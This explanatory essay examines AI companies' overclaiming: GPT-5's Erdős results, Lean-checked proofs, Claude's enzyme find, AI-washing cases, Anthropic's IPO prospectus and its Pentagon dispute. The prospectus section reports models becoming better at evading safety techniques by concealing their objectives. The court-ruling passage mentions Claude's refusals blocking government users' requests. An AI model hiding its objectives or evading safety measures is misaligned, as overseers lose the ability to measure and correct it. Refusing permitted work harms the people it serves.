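On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that its model GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by discovering that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (eWeek, *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype*, 2025).

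Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. Other OpenAI employees who had repeated the claim apologised, writes Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

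Sellke's phrase was accurate because it included the word "listed", which Weil dropped when he wrote "previously unsolved". But to understand Sellke's caveat, readers needed to know that the list showed only what Bloom had come across. The phrase "found solutions" was also confusing, because it can mean either locating a paper or working out a proof. The Decoder criticises Bubeck for using it too, although he knew what GPT-5 had done. There is no sign that Weil meant to deceive, but his mistake made his company look better, and a message to Bloom would have prevented it.

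The literature searches that GPT-5 had actually done were useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, November 2025) describes them in detail. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another solution came from a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The references were generally accurate, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

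The same paper includes a warning from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. They asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant, correct proof, and they were excited until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. Checking that the proof was correct had not shown whether it was new. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it found Alon's paper.

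### When AI did solve open problems

Two months later, people still had trouble telling whether a solution was new. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Bloom's site that AI had solved Problem 333 without human help. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728. This time nobody could find an earlier proof, and another AI tool confirmed the logic, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

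Google DeepMind's researchers reported how many problems they had tried as well as how many they had solved. In January, one team tried the company's Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open and announced four new solutions and nine old ones that had been forgotten. In May, another team reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A headline that mentioned only the nine solutions would have been true, but it would have left out that the system failed on 97% of the problems it tried. If the reported cost was for each problem attempted, each solution cost about 39 times as much.

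On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time it published comments from nine leading mathematicians with the result. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation". Seven months after Weil deleted his post, OpenAI had an important new result of the kind he had wrongly announced. Even insiders had not expected it so soon, and Bubeck said the idea would have been laughable "a month ago", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

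### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but the users and developers of Lean, the language it was written in, certified it as correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes their checks.

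Lean made this possible because its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof and accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from what has already been proved. If there is a gap anywhere, the check fails, however famous the author or persuasive the explanation. Human reviewers still have to make sure that the statement proved really is the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean, and that nobody has added an extra axiom. Otherwise, someone could prove an easier statement and call it the Riemann hypothesis. But reviewers can check all this without reading the proof itself, so it is hard to overclaim about whether a theorem is true.

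Proofs in ordinary language don't have this advantage. Bloom complains that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read, with AI having written the proof, checked it and drafted the text. AI has made such papers easy to produce, but checking them still takes an expert's time.

A Lean file also doesn't show how many attempts failed before its authors found the proof, or how much human guidance mattered. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

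People also disagree about what counts as human help. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot criticize each solution, and repeated this until one looked workable. Price says he lacks the training to verify the results, so he probably supplied little of the mathematics. But he and Barreto chose the problems, designed the prompts and decided which answers to keep.

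Fixing the conditions in advance is a better way to measure what AI can do alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives every model the same open problems and the same published software, with no human guidance. The results show what models can do unaided on those problems, but not how much help a model received with a particular famous proof.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean to settle whether a discovery is real. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted for editing genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the new system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). A DNA sequence's similarity to a known one can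 suggest its function, but only laboratory experiments can confirm it.

There was also a dispute about who had found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. A literature search quickly settled the Erdős claims, but it cannot find unpublished work. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

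Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. If so, the discovery could be real and independent, and Anthropic would have overstated only Claude's share of the work. Outsiders can't check this without the agents' instructions and logs, which Anthropic could let an independent reviewer read. The Copenhagen team could also show its dated notes.

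### What fast, cheap checks change

Suppose an exaggerated claim brings a company publicity worth $1 million a day until somebody corrects it, and the correction costs $10 million in lost trust. The company loses $9 million overall if the correction comes after one day, but gains about $80 million if it takes three months. A company that calculates this way will exaggerate only when others would be slow to check the claim.

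But people also overclaim without weighing the consequences. Weil made his claim even though anyone could have checked it by reading the papers that GPT-5 had found. The mistake was corrected sooner because it was easy to check. Meta's announcement is harder to explain as carelessness, because the company described the version it had entered as experimental, and LMArena could easily test the released one. Perhaps Meta expected the launch-day headlines to help it more than the later correction would hurt it.

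Easy checks also help companies with real results. OpenAI had reason to seek outside comments on the unit distance result, because after October few people would have believed the claim without them. In January 2026 Weil was already describing GPT-5 as a sparring partner for scientists, in what The Decoder calls a humbler tone. This doesn't prove that being caught makes people careful, since it is only one company's behaviour and OpenAI also had a much better result to announce in May.

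Mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how reliable AI companies' other claims are. It is one of the few fields in which outsiders can confirm a breakthrough within days, and even there they usually can't verify how much the AI did alone. Customers have no tool like a proof checker for testing whether a model will do a clerk's work reliably for a year.

### Three questions for policymakers

Officials who can't run tests can at least compare a claim with the evidence for it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide from the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests that they ask three questions:

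1. What exactly is the company claiming?
2. What did it actually test?
3. Do the two match?

The guide distinguishes what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A high score in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Companies often cite GPQA scores as evidence of a general ability to reason.

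Asking these questions would have exposed both 2025 overclaims. Meta promoted one version of Maverick with another version's score, and Weil claimed that problems were unsolved when the evidence showed only that a website listed them as open.

The framework works less well when the missing information is about how the company got the result. A claim can match its test and still rest on a score that was the highest of 27 partly by luck, so officials should also ask how many versions the company tried and what happened to the rest. They would need the company's records to check the answer, just as they would to learn how much people had guided the search for the enzyme. For abstract qualities such as reasoning, they would also need experts to judge whether the test and the claim match.

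The framework can show that a claim lacks support, but not that it is false. In September 2025 the guide warned that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, would not show that an AI system could reason like an expert mathematician. This was a sound point about the evidence, but an official who took it as a forecast would have been badly wrong, because 14 months later Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

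## What AI companies tell investors, and what the law does about it

American law protects investors from exaggerated claims better than it protects the readers of a press release. A company that misleads investors about its technology can face lawsuits, fines and criminal charges. But investors in young companies are strongly drawn to large promises because of how they make their money.

### Why start-up investors like long shots

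Most start-ups lose money for their investors, and a few make profits large enough to cover those losses. Correlation Ventures, an American investment firm, examined more than 21,000 investments that venture funds made between 2004 and 2013. About 65% returned less than the amount invested, and about 4% returned at least ten times that amount.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups. A modest start-up has an 80% chance of returning 1.5 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing, so $5 million becomes $6 million on average. A long shot has only a 5% chance of success but would return 60 times the investment, so $5 million becomes $15 million on average. A fund that backs 20 independent long shots has a 36% chance of losing everything, but it may still prefer them because a single success returns $300 million.

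A founder with a sound but modest business therefore has a reason to present it as the start of a vast one. Investors add to this pressure because they have backers of their own. Perrie Weiner, a securities litigator at Baker McKenzie, writes that private equity firms need to invest their backers' money and stay relevant to them while deals are scarce, which tempts the firms to accept ambitious stories about technology with less checking than usual (*Inflated AI claims are under fire*, Weiner, 2026).

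A founder can make a bold forecast without overclaiming by disclosing that it is a long shot. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. A founder who gives the company a 5% chance of replacing most call-centre workers is well calibrated if the evidence supports 5%, even though 19 out of 20 such founders will fail. The founder would be overclaiming by saying that the company will replace those workers, or by saying 5% when the evidence supports 1%. At 1%, a fund that invests $5 million would get back $3 million on average, so the investment is a bad one.

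The fund would struggle to detect this exaggeration from its results. If all 20 founders claimed a 5% chance of success when the true chance was 1%, the chance that every start-up would fail is 82%, compared with 36% if the founders were right. Twenty failures are therefore only 2.3 times as likely if the founders exaggerated, so they are only weak evidence of exaggeration.

### What a company may legally say

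Suppose a company sells AI for accountants. It could tell investors that its AI is "transformative", that it expects the AI to do a junior accountant's work by 2028, or that the AI already does this work. American law treats these claims differently.

The first is vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. Courts usually reject lawsuits over it because they assume that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

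The third is a statement of present fact, and it carries the most legal risk for a company if it is false. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, investors who sue must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The rule covers private start-ups as well as listed companies.

The second claim is a forecast. Since 1995 a "safe harbour" has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company qualifies if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. Because either condition is enough, several courts have held that meaningful warnings protect even a forecast the speaker did not believe. The safe harbour does not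 stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, from bringing a case.

The 1995 law expressly excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. It also leaves out most private start-ups, because it covers only companies that already file public reports. A company making its first offering can still rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, under which specific warnings next to a forecast may keep the forecast from being misleading.

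Share offerings also carry stricter liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false or misleading statement in the offering's registration documents without proving that the company knew it was false. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Buyers can recover at most the amount the shares fell below the offering price, minus any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause.

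The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not false merely because it turns out wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. If the accounting company said it believed its AI would be ready by 2028, but left out that it had never tested the AI on real accounts, investors could challenge the omission without waiting for 2028. SEC staff said in June 2024 that they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. This guidance created no new obligations.

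### The AI-washing cases

AI washing means misleading investors or customers about whether a company uses AI or what its AI can do. The table covers the best-known American cases. The first three companies settled with the SEC, and the account of Nate comes from charges prosecutors brought against its founder, Albert Saniger.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Consequence |
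|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had never used the data this way | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not substantiate the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human order-takers | Another company's software ran the early units, and people helped with most orders on Presto's own version | An order to stop, but no penalty |
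| Nate (2025) | Its AI completed purchases on any shopping site | Contractors, many of them in the Philippines, made the purchases by hand | Criminal charges with up to 20 years in prison on each count |

All four cases concern present facts that insiders could easily have checked. Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in this way, but it kept claiming until 2023 that it did. The table includes no failed forecasts, probably because it is much harder to prove that a forecaster was dishonest.

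Nate's investors, who put in more than $40 million, could not tell by trying the app whether software or a contractor was typing in the address, because the purchase went through either way. They needed to see how the work was done, but prosecutors say that Saniger hid the true automation rate, which was close to zero, from investors and most employees. Similarly, in the disputes over how much people had helped AI find proofs and enzymes, the results alone did not show how much of the work people had done.

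Some fraud cases involving AI companies have little to do with AI. Prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, whose company AllHere made a chatbot for schools, with defrauding investors, mainly by inventing revenue and customers (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). In a 2026 case, the SEC alleged that two shell entities had taken $12.5 million from more than 300 investors by offering AI trading signals that never existed (*Fake signals, frozen accounts*, Romero, 2026). Presto, by contrast, had a real product and exaggerated what it could do.

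The SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, similarly distinguishes between people who use AI to deceive social media users and companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his lawyers are looking for both. In an interview that Reuters published on 30 October 2026, he said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors and that inaccurate statements about risks could lead to action. EconoTimes points out that Reuters named no company under examination.

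### Are the penalties large enough to deter?

The SEC's penalties look too small to deter a company that weighs them against the money it could raise. Suppose an exaggeration brings a start-up an extra $5 million and carries a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Delphia paid $225,000. A fine of that size is less than 5% of the start-up's gain, so it would not outweigh the gain even if the start-up were certain to be caught.

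In the year to September 2026, the SEC obtained $343 million in civil penalties and brought 235 standalone actions, an average of about $1.5 million per action (SEC, 2026). The SEC can also make wrongdoers give up their profits, but this only returns them to where they started, and it works badly against a company that has already spent the money. The SEC took Presto's poor finances into account when it decided not to fine the company. A start-up whose promises have failed may have little money left, so fines are weakest against some of the companies that most need deterring.

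Personal liability avoids this problem, because a founder can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. Two-thirds of the SEC's standalone actions that year included charges against at least one individual. But prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier when a founder has hidden the use of contractors than when a founder has been too optimistic.

Listed companies also face private lawsuits. Weiner cites a count of 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, a large majority of which alleged that companies had overstated or misrepresented their AI. That is about ten a year, out of more than 200 securities class actions that American investors file annually. These are accusations, so the count does not show how many companies had overstated their AI. Weiner, whose firm defends companies, also observes that many disputes have moved from whether the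 AI exists to whether it improves the business. A judge will find the second question harder to settle.

A public company accused of exaggerating its use of AI can lose market value before any court rules on the claim. In early 2024 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, accused the data company Innodata of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. Its shares fell 30% and investors sued. Short sellers have a financial reason to investigate claims that nobody else will check, but they can also profit from false accusations that others believe. Investors can't easily bet against a private start-up such as Nate, so exaggeration is safest while a company is young and has few investors.

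### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share offering on 26 October 2026. If legal liability makes companies more careful about what they say, the prospectus should contain weaker claims about what Anthropic's AI will do, and a fuller account of what could go wrong, than the chief executive's interviews and essays.

The company eventually sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a misleading statement in the offering documents caused the price to fall to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total, around 80,000 times what Delphia and Global Predictions paid combined.

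In its prospectus, Anthropic still held out the possibility of an "age of miracles", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the pitch to investors in November (*Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, Dina, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Investors would find it hard to sue over either claim, because an age of miracles is too vague for a court to call false and the plan is a forecast accompanied by warnings. Strict liability therefore gives a company more reason to remove checkable falsehoods than to lower its ambitions.

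Anthropic's warnings to investors run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Meta went public in 2012, and Anthropic's warnings are only 38% longer than Quantinuum's, so much of the length may reflect how lawyers now write about new technology.

### Candour or self-protection

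Some of the warnings suggest that liability does make companies candid, because a company that cared only about selling shares would have left them out. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes many of them. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It told investors that the models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its safety research, so misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

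Investors also learned facts that outsiders had been guessing at. Earlier in the year PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data to investors, had listed open questions about Anthropic's governance, including whether its founders would keep control. Mowshowitz found from the prospectus that they largely would, through a special class of share. He also worked out that the company had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Liability works best on claims like this figure, which would be easy to expose if false.

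But liability cannot explain why Anthropic warned about catastrophe at all, because it had been giving similar warnings for years, when no offering obliged it to. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) argues that the warning is there because securities law requires it. The law may have shaped the wording and added detail about the business, while the subject came from the company's own views.

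The more cynical reading is that long lists of risks protect the company more than they inform anyone. Adding a warning costs almost nothing, while leaving one out could cost billions if that risk materialises, so a cautious lawyer will include everything. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed. It covers catastrophes as well as business problems such as competition and the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

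Courts limit this tactic by giving generic warnings less protection than specific ones, which is one reason the lists keep growing. They may also treat a warning as misleading if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data this way. Anthropic may have had such cases in mind when it wrote that attackers "have already" used AI in high-profile cyberattacks.

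Investors learn little from a warning that a company would have given even if the danger were much smaller. Any AI company could warn that its systems might cause harm, but one whose models had never concealed their objectives would be unlikely to write that they had become better at it. The prospectus therefore contains real information, but investors have to find it among tens of thousands of words that could appear in almost any filing.

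Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's list of risks treats rogue agents and job losses as possible harms to the company and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else (*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti, 2026). The political blogger P. M. Carpenter quotes Anthropic's warning that flaws could pass from one generation of Claude to the next and become hard to detect. The consequence Anthropic gave was that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected" (*Anthropic’s IPO statement*, Carpenter, 2026). A prospectus is supposed to focus on risks to the company, since its purpose is to inform people who buy the shares. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public, which could draw on a register of AI harms that he created.

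### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thinks Anthropic also understated how much it would give up for safety.

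Mowshowitz seems to contradict the news reports because he was comparing the warnings with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. The journalists, who called them some of the most extreme warnings ever to appear in a prospectus, were comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. In September, one Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10% (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026)). In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the technology "could pose" existential risks and acknowledged that people at the company shared this concern.

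"Could" applies to a chance of one in a million as well as one in four. If the evidence supports Amodei's estimate, the sentence is an underclaim, meaning that it states the danger more weakly than the evidence supports. Anthropic could reply that the estimate is one person's judgement about AI in general, and that a company should not present it to investors as a finding. That is a fair reason to leave the number out, but Anthropic could still have told investors that its chief executive holds this view and that others disagree.

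Legal liability gives a company little reason to describe the risk of extinction accurately, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no shareholders to sue. It would also destroy every other investment, so the risk hardly helps an investor choose between Anthropic's shares and another company's. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic but left the courts and the stock market standing, shareholders could sue, and knowing the risk beforehand would have helped them choose where to invest. The warnings about insurance and cyberattacks are much more concrete.

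Other kinds of lawsuit can even give companies a reason to be vague. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic listed its own openness among the risks to its business, because its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Someone harmed by a model could quote those statements to show that the company knew of the danger. A company may therefore face claims from shareholders if it admits too little and from victims if it admits too much. Saying that a harm "could" happen offers some protection against both. However, a company trying to attract investors would use similar wording, and we can't tell from the prospectus alone which motive mattered more.

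### What investors did with the warnings

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and demand pushed the final price to $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering, and trading began on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, Stan, 2026).

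Investors may have already known about the dangers, or dismissed the warnings as routine legal language. Some may have taken the danger as a sign of how powerful the technology is. Like the venture fund backing long shots, they may also have reasoned that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does. Whatever the investors' reasons, a company that feared candour about risks would ruin its offering now has a large counterexample.

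This is only one case, though, and OpenAI would be the natural comparison. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed that it was doing the same. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported on 1 December that OpenAI had moved the offering to the first half of 2027. It had also cut the amount it hopes to raise privately from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had expected. American rules let a company keep such a filing confidential until about two weeks before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Once OpenAI publishes its prospectus, readers can check whether a company with the same legal duties, but less of a reputation for warning about its own technology,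 describes the dangers in similar terms.

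## What governments reward: fewer limits as customers, fewer dangers as regulators

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter investors. But earlier in 2026, Anthropic had told the American military that its AI could not safely do something the military wanted permission to use it for, and the company lost the military as a customer.

Governments buy from AI developers and also regulate them. As customers, they pay for what a system can do and dislike limits on how they can use it, so developers have reason to keep quiet about limits. Developers also have reason to keep quiet about dangers, because regulators can delay a system that looks dangerous.

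### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

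Judge Rita Lin lists the undisputed facts of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

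Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic set the limits because it knew the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not because it doubted the military's expertise. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

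Amodei refused in public two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance, however, because he considered it "incompatible with democratic values", and a more reliable model would not have resolved that objection. Greater reliability might have made surveillance worse, because he feared AI's power to assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

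At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

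Hegseth had used two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
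| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

The two courts agree more about the law than their results suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower law, but they held that the broader law requires no bad motive. They did disagree with her about why the government had acted.

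Anthropic is therefore free of one designation but still subject to the other. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). The government said it would appeal against Lin's decision (The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

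### Was this punishment for admitting a limit?

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, refused to sign a contract that would have allowed that use, and argued about it in public. Any of these could have provoked the government, but the evidence is weakest for the statement about reliability.

Hegseth did not seem to mind hearing that Claude had limits. At the February meeting he praised its "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He objected that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). According to the Congressional Research Service, the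 Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon would probably not have objected if Anthropic had put its warning in a user manual and signed the contract.

In April the appeals court called Anthropic's refusal to sign the impetus for the designation, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Lin did not think the refusal was enough to explain what the government did. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the same restrictions were in force, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum justifying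 the label. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly.

Each court better explains part of what happened. The Pentagon demanded the contract term months before the public quarrel, so Anthropic's refusal can explain why it lost its military work. But the refusal can't easily explain why Hegseth also forbade contractors to buy Claude for purposes unrelated to the military. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to do so. So broad a ban looks more like an attempt to make an example of a critic.

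Neither court found that the government had punished Anthropic merely for admitting a limit. But a supplier that sincerely believes its product would kill the wrong people can act on that belief only by refusing to sell it for that use. A customer that punishes the refusal therefore makes the admission risky too, at least for suppliers who mean it. Anthropic's case differs from that of the experts in the earlier sections, who feared that admitting ignorance would make them look incompetent. The Pentagon still admired Claude, but Anthropic was punished for acting on what it had admitted.

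Because Anthropic also objected to surveillance, we can't tell what it would have lost by making the reliability claim alone. It might have settled a dispute about weapons by agreeing to test Claude again in a year. It couldn't offer a similar compromise on surveillance, because that objection didn't depend on how well Claude worked.

### The government's case

The government argued that a military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over how that military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

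After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that.

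Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The appeals court relied on a better argument, about future versions of Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the refusals Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The judges wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "that remain trapped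 in amber", so it would still depend on Anthropic for new versions, even though it could test each one before installing it.

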